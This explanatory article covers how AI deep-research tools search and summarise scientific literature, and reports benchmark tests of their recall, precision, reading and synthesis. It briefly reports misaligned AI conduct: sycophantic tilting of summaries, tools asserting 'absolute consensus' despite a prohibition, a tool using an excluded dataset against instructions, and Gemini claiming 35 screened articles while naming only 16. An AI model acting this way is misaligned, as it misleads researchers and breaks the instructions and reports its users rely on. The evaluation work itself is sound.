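# AI-assisted literature search: how well it maps a field and how prompt wording steers its summaries

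## What it means to map a field, and how AI search tools go about it

AI-assisted literature search is the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find the papers on a research question, choose among them and summarise their findings. Scientists publish millions of papers a year, and Asai (2024) pointed out in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* that this growth makes it hard to keep up with even a single subfield. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI tools across the whole research process up to June 2026 and counted literature review among the areas maturing fastest. The tools were getting better at retrieving and summarising individual papers, but they still had trouble citing faithfully, covering a field completely and working out how papers relate to one another.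 Those weaknesses are often tolerable for someone who needs a single fact, but not for a newcomer who wants to know what a whole field contains.

### What a map has to contain

A usable map of a field lists the relevant papers, shows which ones matter most, and describes researchers' main positions and where they agree or conflict. A bibliography of a hundred correct titles only lists the papers, so a newcomer cannot tell from it which work other researchers build on, or whether twenty of the titles come from one laboratory defending one view.

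Review methodologists have a formal procedure for part of this job, the mapping review. Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps*, describe it as a way of sorting the literature on a broad question to show trends, gaps and areas of consensus or contention. Mapping reviewers usually record only high-level facts about each study, such as its design and population. Their map can therefore show that a topic has many short trials and no long ones, but not what the trials found. Identifying the positions and disagreements also requires reading the results. Hauser (2025), in *The future of reviews*, sees the value of a literature review in this kind of reading, which spots patterns and blind spots and connects studies that seem unrelated.

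Some AI tools now try to produce these parts of a map directly. The librarian Aaron Tay surveyed them in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched. His *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* lists timelines, foundational papers, leading contributors, tables of claims and evidence, research gaps and suggested reading orders among the things a good tool should offer. Undermind, a search tool for academic papers, identifies foundational work by collecting the papers it judges relevant and finding the works they cite most. Consensus, a competitor, sorts papers into "yes", "no" and "possibly" when the user asks a yes-or-no question. Both methods start from the papers the search has already found. If the search misses a whole branch of the literature, the tool doesn't count the citations that would have marked that branch's founding paper as important, and the branch's conclusions are missing from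 the yes-or-no tally.

### Systematic and narrative reviews

The strictest way to assemble the literature on a question is a systematic review, in which reviewers follow a written protocol to search named databases and apply stated rules for including studies. *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems* lists the usual stages: a review question, a conceptual framework, inclusion criteria, a search strategy, screening, coding information from each study, appraising quality and relevance, and a synthesis that answers the question. The reviewers set the criteria before they see the results, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient study later.

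Khalil and colleagues recommend similar safeguards for mapping reviews. They advise that two or more people screen titles and abstracts independently, and that the team record why it included or excluded each paper. They also consider a search of one database inadequate, even one as large as Web of Science. Human reviewers often fall short of these standards. In earlier work, Khalil and colleagues found that more than 70% of published mapping reviews had no protocol.

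A quick narrative review follows none of these procedures. Its author searches until the picture seems clear, picks papers by judgement and combines them into a narrative. That can be the right choice for getting an initial overview, and an openly non-systematic snapshot can help a team plan a systematic review. The weak point is how papers are selected. Tay admits to slanting literature reviews so that they subtly support the research question of the paper at hand, and readers have no protocol to check the selection against.

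Most AI-written reports are closer to narrative reviews than to systematic ones, though their length and many citations can make them look systematic. The model devises many of its searches as it goes, and the user usually sets no inclusion rules in advance. Some tools disclose their queries and the number of papers each step added, but Tay expects that a systematic-review specialist would find these details sparse. Tay recommends the tools for getting oriented before reading the papers, and treats formal evidence synthesis as a separate matter. One objection is that newcomers are the least able to spot errors. Tay replies that a few wrong sentences do little harm to someone who wants the gist and will go on to read the papers. That reply works for scattered mistakes, but less well when a report omits a school of thought, because the reading list the newcomer takes from it will omit that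 school too.

### Kinds of tool

The simplest tool is a chatbot that answers without searching. It generates text from patterns learned in training, so it has no document to point to when it names a paper. Ai2, the research institute that built OpenScholar, wrote in its announcement *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources when a user asks for evidence. Ai2 was promoting an alternative, but the problem is familiar.

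The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question rather than from memory alone. In its basic form, the system runs one search and gives the model the retrieved passages to answer from. This makes the model less likely to invent information, but it still can. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that evidence summaries can reflect a model's training data instead of the retrieved papers, and recommends verifying citations as well as grounding the answer in documents.

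A deep-research tool is an AI product that plans and runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. In *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that in basic retrieval the model is simply given the results of one query, whereas a deep-research system chooses what to look for next based on what it has read. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell general-purpose versions that work mainly on the open web.

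Specialised scholarly tools search collections of academic papers. OpenScholar searches a large body of open-access papers and writes answers with citations. Elicit, a commercial product, searches more than 138 million papers, by the company's count, drawn from the research databases Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex. It leaves out books and dissertations. When a paper is behind a paywall and the user has not connected a subscription, Elicit works from the title and abstract. Tay, judging the products of mid-2025, preferred such tools to the general ones for academic work. But a humanities researcher who commented on Tay's article reported that OpenAI's tool was better at introducing humanities subjects, apparently because the academic databases hold few of the monographs those subjects rely on.

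Other tools read only what the user supplies. The best-known example is Google's Gemini Notebook, which was called NotebookLM until July 2026 (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). According to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, its chat answers draw only on the sources in the notebook and link to the quoted passages. Such a tool can summarise the papers it is given without any sign that others exist. However, the categories have begun to merge. In *NotebookLM adds Deep Research and support for more source types*, Agrawal and Wang (2025) announced a function that finds sources to add, so users now have to know whether a notebook holds hand-picked papers or the results of an automated search.

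### One question, from request to report

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT's deep-research tool, "Do air purifiers in classrooms improve pupils' test scores?" According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool may first ask clarifying questions. It then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can also limit the search to particular websites or files.

The research model may work from a different prompt than the one the user typed. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, which still names the older models o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research, explains that in ChatGPT an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 first asks clarifying questions, then uses the request and the user's answers to write a more detailed prompt for the research model. Developers who use the same research models through OpenAI's API have to build this step themselves. Otherwise, the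 model works directly from the prompt they send.

Zhang and colleagues write the next two steps as formulas. A planning model turns the question into a list of subgoals:

$$P = M^{\text{plan}}(q_0, K; \theta)$$

Here $q_0$ is the user's question, $K$ is the context and prior knowledge available to the system, $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters, and $P$ is the plan, a sequence of subgoals $s_1$ to $s_n$. For the classroom question these might be typical pollution levels in schools, trials of purifiers, and effects on attendance and on test results. A second model then writes a set of search queries $Q_i$ for each subgoal:

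$$Q_i = M^{\text{ask}}(P, s_i, E; \theta)$$

The new term, $E$, is the evidence gathered so far. The user's question does not appear in the second formula, but its wording still influences the queries through the plan, and the evidence from early queries then influences later ones. A bias in the plan can therefore affect the whole search. Zhang and colleagues caution that current plans are often brittle when the question is ambiguous, and that a mistaken step can cause errors in later ones.

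The queries go to a web search engine or an index of papers, which returns a list of candidates. Many scholarly tools use semantic search, which compares numerical representations of the meaning of texts, so a query about purifiers can match a paper about "air cleaning devices". Some also follow citations from one paper to the next. A single word can affect the results. Khalil and colleagues advise reviewers who study strategies to reduce the risks of air pollution to leave words like "reducing" out of the search, because the extra term restricts the results. "Improve" in the classroom question is a similar word. Semantic search does not require an exact match, but it still includes the word when it computes similarity.

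Next the model ranks the candidates and opens some of them. OpenAI's developer guide lists three logged web actions: running a search, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. Developers can cap the number of these calls to save time and money. Elicit's research reports have had a more visible limit. In the version that Oregon State University described to its library users in 2025, users could choose 10, 25 or 40 sources. A relevant paper can therefore be left out because the index lacks it, no query matches it, the model ranks it too low to open, or the model reads it but doesn't include it.

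Finally, the model writes the report. Kong and colleagues summarise the cycle as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize", and the middle steps may repeat many times before the writing begins. ChatGPT's report comes with a list of its sources and a history of the research activity.

The user's wording passes from the request and the answers to clarifying questions into the expanded prompt, the plan and the queries. It also affects which papers the model judges relevant, because relevance depends on the question. When the model writes the summary, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe or want) can tilt the result even if the sources stay the same. The wording cannot change what the index holds. A user who reads the editable plan can catch a loaded word before the search starts.

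### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search has done. Recall, which reviewers also call sensitivity, is the share of the relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of the papers returned that are relevant. Suppose that 100 relevant papers exist, and that a tool returns 50 papers, of which 40 are relevant:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{40}{100} = 40\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%$$

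Sensitivity and precision tend to trade off. A tool that returned every paper in its index would find all the relevant ones there but bury them among irrelevant results, while a tool that returned only its three safest matches might reach perfect precision but miss nearly all the relevant papers. Systematic reviewers accept many irrelevant results so that they miss few relevant papers. AI tools have tended to favor precision instead. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on these products, reports higher precision but lower sensitivity for Elicit than for completed evidence-synthesis searches.

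A reader can check precision from the report alone by opening all 50 papers and counting the 10 that do not belong. Recall depends on the total number of relevant papers, which the report does not contain. If there were 400 relevant papers instead of 100, the tool could return the same 50 and write the same text, but its recall would be 10%. An expert who notices that a well-known paper is missing can tell that recall is below 100%, but not how far below. To measure recall, testers need an independent list of the relevant papers. They usually take it from a benchmark review, a published human review whose list of papers serves as the answer key.

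A large index doesn't guarantee that a tool will map a field well either. Elicit cites an April 2025 study of 1,249 papers used in international clinical guidelines. OpenAlex contained 98.6% of them, and Semantic Scholar contained 98.3%. Figures like these set an upper limit on recall for that kind of literature, but a search can still miss papers that are in the index.

Even when a tool's recall is known, it reveals little about how well the results represent the field, because recall counts every paper alike. Suppose that 70 of the 100 relevant papers on classroom purifiers found a benefit and 30 found none. One tool returns 28 papers that found a benefit, 12 that found none, and 10 irrelevant papers. Another returns 40 that found a benefit, none that did not, and 10 irrelevant papers. Both have a recall of 40% and a precision of 80%, but the second tool's results give its user the false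 impression that the relevant papers all agree.

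## A complete test against a known set of 102 articles

Most tests of AI search tools cover one part of a literature review, such as whether the references exist. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested every step on one topic, from finding and reading the papers to writing a synthesis and proposing new research. They could count what the tools missed because David Schultz, a meteorologist, had already led a human review of the same topic and had its full list of papers.

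### The benchmark review and the tools

The topic is the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. A layer of hot, dry air flows north and settles above warmer, moister air near the ground. The dry layer acts as a lid, and when the moist air breaks through it, the storms can be violent. *Spanish Plume Literature Review and Case Studies* (Schultz, Lowe and Herrerias Azcue, 2024) lists the 102 journal articles used in the human review, which date from 1968 to 2023. The reviewers found them by searching Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume".

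Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the plume only in passing, 14 make it an integral part of their argument, and four are specifically about it, including the 1968 paper by Carlson and Ludlam that first described the mechanism. Al Kalbani and colleagues call the 18 articles in the latter two groups "substantial". The human reviewers also found that the literature was of poor quality. Some articles use the term correctly for the dry air aloft, others wrongly apply it to the humid air near the ground, and many state where the air comes from without giving evidence. A good synthesis would have to mention these problems.

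The team tested six tools in July and August 2026, using each company's entry-level paid plan. Three were the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Two were coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which run on the user's computer and can use its files and web browser. The sixth was Gemini Notebook. All three companies have since released newer models than the ones tested. The team ran each tool once per task, with one prompt for each task, so it could not measure how much the scores would change on a second run or with different wording.

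### Finding the articles

The team gave five tools the same search prompt, which named the four places the human reviewers had searched, required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article, and asked for as many articles as possible. Each tool found fewer than half of the 102 articles. The team then signed in to a university library and repeated the search with the two coding agents.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | Found after library login |
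|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web, Research mode) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |
| At least one of the five | | 57 | |

In the first search, recall ranged from 7% to 41%. Precision was far better, since every tool except Gemini reported only articles that were in the benchmark. A user who checked Claude Code's 15 articles would have found no errors and no sign that it had missed another 87. Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Together, the five tools found 57 articles, only 15 more than Codex found alone.

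These figures are a poor guide to how well the tools would search for a topic. The exact phrase made relevance easy to judge, since an article either contains it or doesn't. But it also made many articles hard to find, because a paper about something else may mention the phrase only in passing. A newcomer to the Spanish plume wouldn't need most of those papers. The 18 substantial articles matter more, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of them.

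The team also ran the search in Gemini Notebook but discarded the result because its sources included the benchmark's public dataset, despite an instruction in the prompt to exclude it. The published review may have been in the other models' training data. Either kind of leak would tend to raise a tool's score, so leaks can't explain the low scores.

### What kept the tools out

Some of the barriers were subscriptions. Neither coding agent could use Web of Science without the university's account, and many of the articles were behind publishers' paywalls.

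Free articles could be out of reach too, because some websites refuse automated requests. The benchmark contains 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, which makes its journal articles free to read after one year. Before the login, Codex found 8 of them. The society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from software) and Claude Code after 15 results. According to its *Search Help*, Google Scholar offers no bulk access to its records and asks people who write automated software to respect its robots.txt file, which sets out where such software may go on the site. Penn Libraries warns that at busy times Google Scholar also mistakes people who arrive through the library's proxy for bots.

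A tool that has access to a database may still be unable to search the full text of its articles. McNae, a librarian at the University of St Andrews, explains in *Which fields are included in a topic search in Web of Science?* that a topic search covers titles, abstracts, authors' keywords and extra keywords drawn from the titles of cited articles. It covers abstracts only from 1991 onwards, which makes older papers even harder to find. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Advanced Search Field Tags* doesn't list a field for full text either. Google Scholar does search full text. When Al Kalbani and colleagues searched for "Spanish plume", Web of Science returned 11 results and Google Scholar returned 183.

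The last barrier was scanned pages. The publisher Wiley shows articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 as scanned images, with some searchable details and a reference list, and a search cannot match a phrase inside an image. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require PDF files to have searchable text and direct publishers with scanned pages to Google Book Search. The five tools found only 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 from other journals in the same period. However, every PDF that the team collected for its later reading test had machine-readable text, so a tool that can download the file may find a phrase that a search of the publisher's web page would miss.

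### Was access the main limit?

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that "access, not capability, limited what the tools found". Their best evidence is the login test, in which they ran Codex and Claude Code twice with an identical prompt, first with the browser's cookies cleared and then signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. The models were the same in both runs, so better searching skill is an unlikely explanation for such large gains. The login also narrowed the gap between the two agents from 27 articles to 3. Most of the new articles were on Wiley's platform, which holds 62 of the 102. Codex found 21 of those before the login and Claude Code found 12, and each found 53 afterwards.

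The login opened the subscriptions and also got the agents past websites that had blocked them. This doesn't weaken the conclusion much, because both are forms of access. It matters more to a reader without a university account, who can't tell from the test whether paying for subscriptions or getting past the blocks would help more.

Other results fit the conclusion less well. Even with the login, Codex missed 20 articles that the human reviewers had found, and Claude Code missed 23. Claude Code also found only 39% of the articles published before 2000, while Codex found 72% with the same login. Something other than journal subscriptions must explain this gap, though with one run each it could partly be chance. The team did not repeat the login test with the three deep-research tools, so the differences between the tools' totals of 40, 16 and 7 articles remain unexplained. The tools' own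 subscription plans limit how much each run can search, which could account for some of the differences. Gemini's failure to name 19 of its articles had nothing to do with access.

The task also did little to test the tools' skill, because searching for a fixed phrase doesn't require finding other names for the same thing, such as "elevated mixed layer", or deciding which papers are relevant. A question about what causes these storms would require both. The study therefore makes a good case that access was the main limit on this task, but on an ordinary topic search, how well the tools choose search terms and papers would probably matter more.

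### The "missing middle"

Such barriers could also distort which periods of a field's history a tool covers. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), the writing scholars Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argued that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle". The reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. According to Academica's summary, *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, they explain the gap by the tools' inability to access many papers published between the 1990s and the early 2020s.

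The Spanish-plume search supports part of the pattern Poe and Dryer described, in that the tools favoured newer papers. Together, the five tools found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onwards (78%) but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). They also found three of the four articles specifically about the plume, including the founding paper from 1968. They found two of the benchmark's four articles from before 1995, but four is too few to show whether coverage recovers for early work. The benchmark also ends in 2023, when Poe and Dryer's recent cluster begins, so most of the "recent" articles here would belong to their missing middle.

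Scanned pages account for only a little of the tilt. Without the 11 old *Weather* articles, the tools' score for work published before 2020 rises from 48% to 53%, still far below the 78% for newer work. The login test is more relevant to Poe and Dryer's explanation, but its results are mixed. Before the login, Codex found 28% of the articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onwards. Afterwards it found 72% and 74%, so the tilt nearly disappeared. Claude Code improved from 6% to 39% on the older articles and from 33% to 93% on the newer ones, so its gap widened.

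### Reading the articles

For the next task, the team gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini Notebook (running Gemini 3.5) the PDFs of all 102 articles and no web access. Each tool had to fill in a table with one row per article and 17 columns, including the term's role in the article, its meaning there, and a supporting quotation with a page number.

The tools copied text well. Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and with correct page numbers. Claude Code supplied 101, also word for word, but three had wrong page numbers. Gemini Notebook changed the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations without marking the change, and gave a correct page for only 42 of the other 94.

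They were much worse at judging how important the plume was to an article. All three correctly classed the 18 substantial articles as substantial. But Codex put 66 of the 84 passing mentions in the same class (79%), Gemini Notebook 65 (77%) and Claude Code 34 (40%). For Codex, this gives:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{18}{18} = 1.00 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{18}{18 + 66} = 0.21$$

Claude Code's recall was also 1.00, and its precision was 18 out of 52, or 0.35. Recall measures only how many of the 18 substantial articles a tool labelled correctly, so mislabelling passing mentions as substantial cannot lower it. A tool that labelled every article substantial without reading any of them would have perfect recall and a precision of 18 out of 102, or 0.18. The precision of Codex and Gemini Notebook was only slightly higher than that.

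Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, makes the same weakness visible in a single number. Here $p_o$ is the share of articles on which the tool and the benchmark agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the two labels. For Codex:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.35 - 0.29}{1 - 0.29} \approx 0.09$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini Notebook also scored 0.09, and Claude Code 0.34.

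Someone who asked Codex which papers discuss the plume in depth would get 84 titles and would think researchers had studied it far more thoroughly than they have. Some of the errors may come from the wording of the task, because a tool that applied a looser definition of "substantial" than Schultz's would make these mistakes. A stricter definition might have reduced them.

Although Codex was over-inclusive in some other columns, it missed most of the articles that described a prefrontal trough, an area of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Of the seven articles marked with this feature in the benchmark, Codex found only one, with no false positives. Gemini Notebook found six but also reported the feature in 33 other articles. A user therefore can't correct a tool's results by assuming that it always includes too much. The tools also had trouble identifying whether an article used "Spanish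 plume" for the stream of air or for the wider weather pattern, the ambiguity central to the human review. They matched the benchmark on 64% to 75% of the articles, depending on the tool and the meaning.

### Writing the synthesis

The same three tools then wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles. The prompt set out ten themes, including the history of the term, the origin of the air, areas of agreement, and disagreements. It required a source and page for every claim and banned outside knowledge. Four of the themes reflected problems the human review had already found, so the task did not test whether a tool would find them unprompted.

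Two experts rated every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written which synthesis. One was Schultz. The other was Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a specialist in severe storms who had not worked on the human review. Their average scores for accuracy and insight, and across all five criteria, were:

| Tool | Schultz: accuracy | Schultz: insight | Schultz: overall | Anderson-Frey: accuracy | Anderson-Frey: insight | Anderson-Frey: overall |
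|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Notebook | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they agreed on little else and gave identical scores only 24% of the time. Schultz clearly preferred Claude Code's synthesis, while Anderson-Frey put Codex first by a margin too small to mean much. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that both experts found little insight in the syntheses. Anderson-Frey's scores fit that conclusion, as does her comment that the output was "just a summary without any insights", but the 4.2 that Schultz gave Claude Code is harder to reconcile with it. The prompt may also have held the tools back, as the team acknowledges, because its rules penalised unsupported statements and included no request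 for interpretation.

The experts did agree that the tools exaggerated how far researchers agree. Although the prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, Gemini Notebook wrote of "absolute consensus". Schultz noticed unusually confident language from all three tools on this theme, which was areas of agreement. Requesting areas of agreement presupposes that some exist, and this may have encouraged the confident language. The literature gave little reason for it. Schultz, Kirshbaum and Young explain in *Europe's Elevated Mixed Layer*, a conference abstract from November 2025, that different authors trace the air to Spain and Portugal, to northern Africa, or to both, often without evidence. The three researchers tracked the air in a plume event from July 2015 and found that most of the air reaching the UK had not crossed the Iberian Peninsula.

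Another mistake came from the articles themselves. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the 102 articles do, although Carlson and Ludlam had defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A user who checked the claim against one of those articles would find that it matched. To catch the error, the user would have to know the original definition or compare the articles with one another, which a synthesis is supposed to do.

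Other errors would have been easier to catch with the articles at hand. Codex quoted nothing directly, and every Claude Code quotation that Schultz checked was accurate. Gemini Notebook used two quotations and got both references wrong. It gave the wrong page number for one, and attributed the other to an article when it really came from a referee's comment on that article's manuscript.

The three tools also made very different selections from the same articles. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 overall. Codex cited 27 articles, 13 of them substantial, and Gemini Notebook cited 41, 16 of them substantial. The articles Codex cited were older, with a median year of 2012 compared with 2015 for the whole set. This suggests that its earlier tilt towards recent papers came from which papers it could access rather than from a preference for new work. Claude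 Code still cited a larger share of the newer articles when it had access to every PDF.

### Proposing new research

The last of the ten themes was open questions. Gemini Notebook listed four gaps and attributed all of them to the articles' authors. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the literature lacked. Both proposed tracing the origin of the air across many events and settling how to define a Spanish plume, close to what the human reviewers had recommended. Schultz rated Claude Code's answer highest, while Anderson-Frey rated the three about equally. All three tools strayed into subjects much broader than the plume.

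This was arguably the tools' most impressive result, but it is also the one that earlier exposure to the human review could most easily have inflated. The review had been public for more than a year, and a model that had seen it in training could have repeated its recommendations without deriving them from the 102 articles.

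## How much other tests found, and what counts as the full literature

The Spanish-plume test used an exact phrase, but a newcomer usually wants the papers on a topic, whatever words those papers use. In 2025 and 2026, several teams asked AI tools for papers by topic and compared the results with expert surveys and systematic reviews. The tools found from 3% to more than 60% of the expected papers. Some tools are better than others, but much of the spread comes from how many papers each tool lists and how the testers chose the expected papers.

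### Expert surveys and the effect of longer lists

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Its answer key comes from 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. Each survey contains a taxonomy, a tree of categories for sorting the field's papers. Annotators with PhDs copied the taxonomies and matched the cited papers to them, which gave 3,815 papers, an average of 53 per survey. In November and December 2025, the team gave seven deep-research tools each survey's title and asked them to collect and organise the relevant papers. OpenAI's tool, then running on the o3 model, did best and found 20.9% of the papers. Gemini found 15.2%, Grok found 12.8%, and Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each found between 3% and 7%.

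The prompts may have lowered some of these scores. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao allowed only papers with arXiv preprints, and a template error made Gemini's prompts give "LLM alignment" as the topic of every survey. Neither fault affected o3. In 119 of the 504 runs, the tools retrieved the source survey itself, whose references were the answer key, but they mostly failed to use this advantage.

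The team later tested three newer models with web search. This time it gave them a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title, so that they could not simply look the survey up. The table compares these models with the two 2025 tools whose list lengths Zhang and colleagues report.

| Tool | Tested | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | late 2025 | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
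| Qwen | late 2025 | 43 | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 2026 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

The best recall rose from about 21% to about 25%, but the lists grew much faster. A short formula connects the columns. If a tool lists $n$ papers and the survey contains $N$, then

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{n}{N}$$

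The average survey had 53 papers and o3 listed only 35, so o3's recall could not have exceeded about 67% even if every paper it listed had been correct. Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 papers, enough to cover all 53, but found only about 13 of them, compared with about 11 for o3.

Recall and precision usually trade off, because a longer list keeps every relevant paper already found but also adds weaker matches. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect within a single search system, which ranked a fixed collection of 140,585 articles for each of 86 published meta-analyses (reviews that statistically combine the results of several studies). The top 20 articles contained 53.5% of the studies in the answer key, at a precision of 34.0%. The top 200 contained 91.7%, at a precision of 8.4%.

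### Comparisons with systematic reviews

Systematic reviews provide a stricter test than surveys because they have written inclusion rules. For *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) used Elicit Pro in February and March 2025 to repeat the searches from four published reviews. Two came from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous systematic reviews of health care. For each review question, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had matched to the original review.

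| Review topic | Recall of original search | Recall of Elicit | Studies outside Elicit's top 500 | Studies Elicit screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 96.6% | 27.6% | 31 | 11 |
| Physical activity programmes | 98.0% | 25.5% | 27 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 92.3% | 69.2% | 12 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 91.1% | 35.6% | 21 | 8 |

Elicit's average recall was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Of the 125 studies that Elicit missed, 91 were lost before screening because they never reached its top 500. Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched, contained 76 of those 91, so a larger index would have helped with only 15.

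The human searches' precision of 7.55% is based on every record the reviewers had to screen, while Elicit's average of 41.8% is based only on the papers that passed its screening, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Before screening, each set of 500 papers contained between 24 and 40 known eligible studies, a precision of about 6%, close to the human figure. Elicit's clearest success was finding 11 eligible studies that the human searchers had missed, several of them in journals outside the main medical databases. This version of Elicit, which Lau and Golder describe as running on GPT-3, is long out of date.

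In May 2025, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues ran a similar comparison, *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, using the literature on artificial intelligence in dental implant treatment. They gave ChatGPT's deep-research tool, which they identify as ChatGPT 4.1, search terms and inclusion rules and told it to search PubMed, the main database of medical research. Two of the researchers did the same search by hand and found 23 eligible articles. ChatGPT found 11 of them, a recall of 47.8%. It took 19 minutes, while the two reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. That time saving makes the tool attractive for a first look at a subject, but the team ran it only once and measured its recall against their own selection.

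More recent chatbots have done better on narrow medical questions, even without a deep-research mode. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026) gave the questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to the ordinary chat versions of three products, all with web search. They asked for individual primary studies and told the chatbots not to use existing reviews. On average, a single response from GPT-5.5 found 63.1% of the studies in the Cochrane review, compared with 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. List length explains much of the gap. GPT-5.5 named an average of 15.8 studies per response and Gemini 3.9, while the average review included 22. Gemini's lists were the most accurate, with 69% of their entries appearing in the Cochrane review.

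The 63.1% may be partly due to earlier reviews of the same questions, which are often available online. A chatbot can collect studies from their reference lists. Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 responses despite the instruction. GPT-5.5 and Gemini mentioned none, but Liu and colleagues did not keep the search histories, so they could not rule out that these models had used one. Consulting an existing review is a sensible way to find studies, but it does not help with a question that nobody has reviewed.

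A test on older and more obscure literature gave lower scores. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) used a table from a 2006 review by Niederer and others. The table lists measurements, taken from 19 papers, of how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control the contraction of heart muscle. Some of the papers date from the 1980s. The team asked seven deep-research tools to find up to 20 primary papers on the subject published before 2005, and ran each tool five times. Claude (at the time of Opus 4.8) found an average of 53.7% of the 19, ChatGPT (at the time of GPT-5.5) found 38.9%, and Edison, a tool built for literature search, found 29.5%. A list of 20 could hold all 19 papers and only one other. Claude's lists averaged 20.6 papers, of which about ten were among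 the 19. Mistral's tool listed only 4.4 papers on average, so it could have found at most 23% of the 19.

### Papers that drop out after the search

Xie and colleagues also measured how many papers a tool finds but then leaves out of its report. For each meta-analysis, they gave a language model the top 200 articles, which contained 91.7% of the studies in the answer key, and had it write a report and list the studies it had included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 listed between 48.4% and 51.2% of the answer-key studies, so they left out about half of the relevant studies they were given. Two deep-research agents running on GPT-5.4, which planned their own searches of the same collection, listed 30.3% and 27.2%.

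The team then gave GPT-5.4 only the studies in the answer key, so a better search could not have improved its report. It listed just 48.0% of them, although the instructions set no limit on the number. Placing the right articles at the top of one agent's search results, however, raised the share it listed from 30.3% to 48.8%. Some of the omissions may have occurred because the models worked mostly from titles and abstracts, which often leave out details that decide whether a study qualifies, such as the comparison group.

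Language models can keep nearly all the relevant papers if the screening procedure keeps doubtful ones. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight (downloadable) models on 42,981 records that a database search had already returned. The models judged each title and abstract separately. The researchers then combined the votes of several models and kept a paper even when only a minority voted for it in the more lenient of two groups. On the test set, this procedure kept every relevant paper and cut the number of records that people had to read by about 90%. Its precision was 27.5%, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers accepted a recall of 98%.

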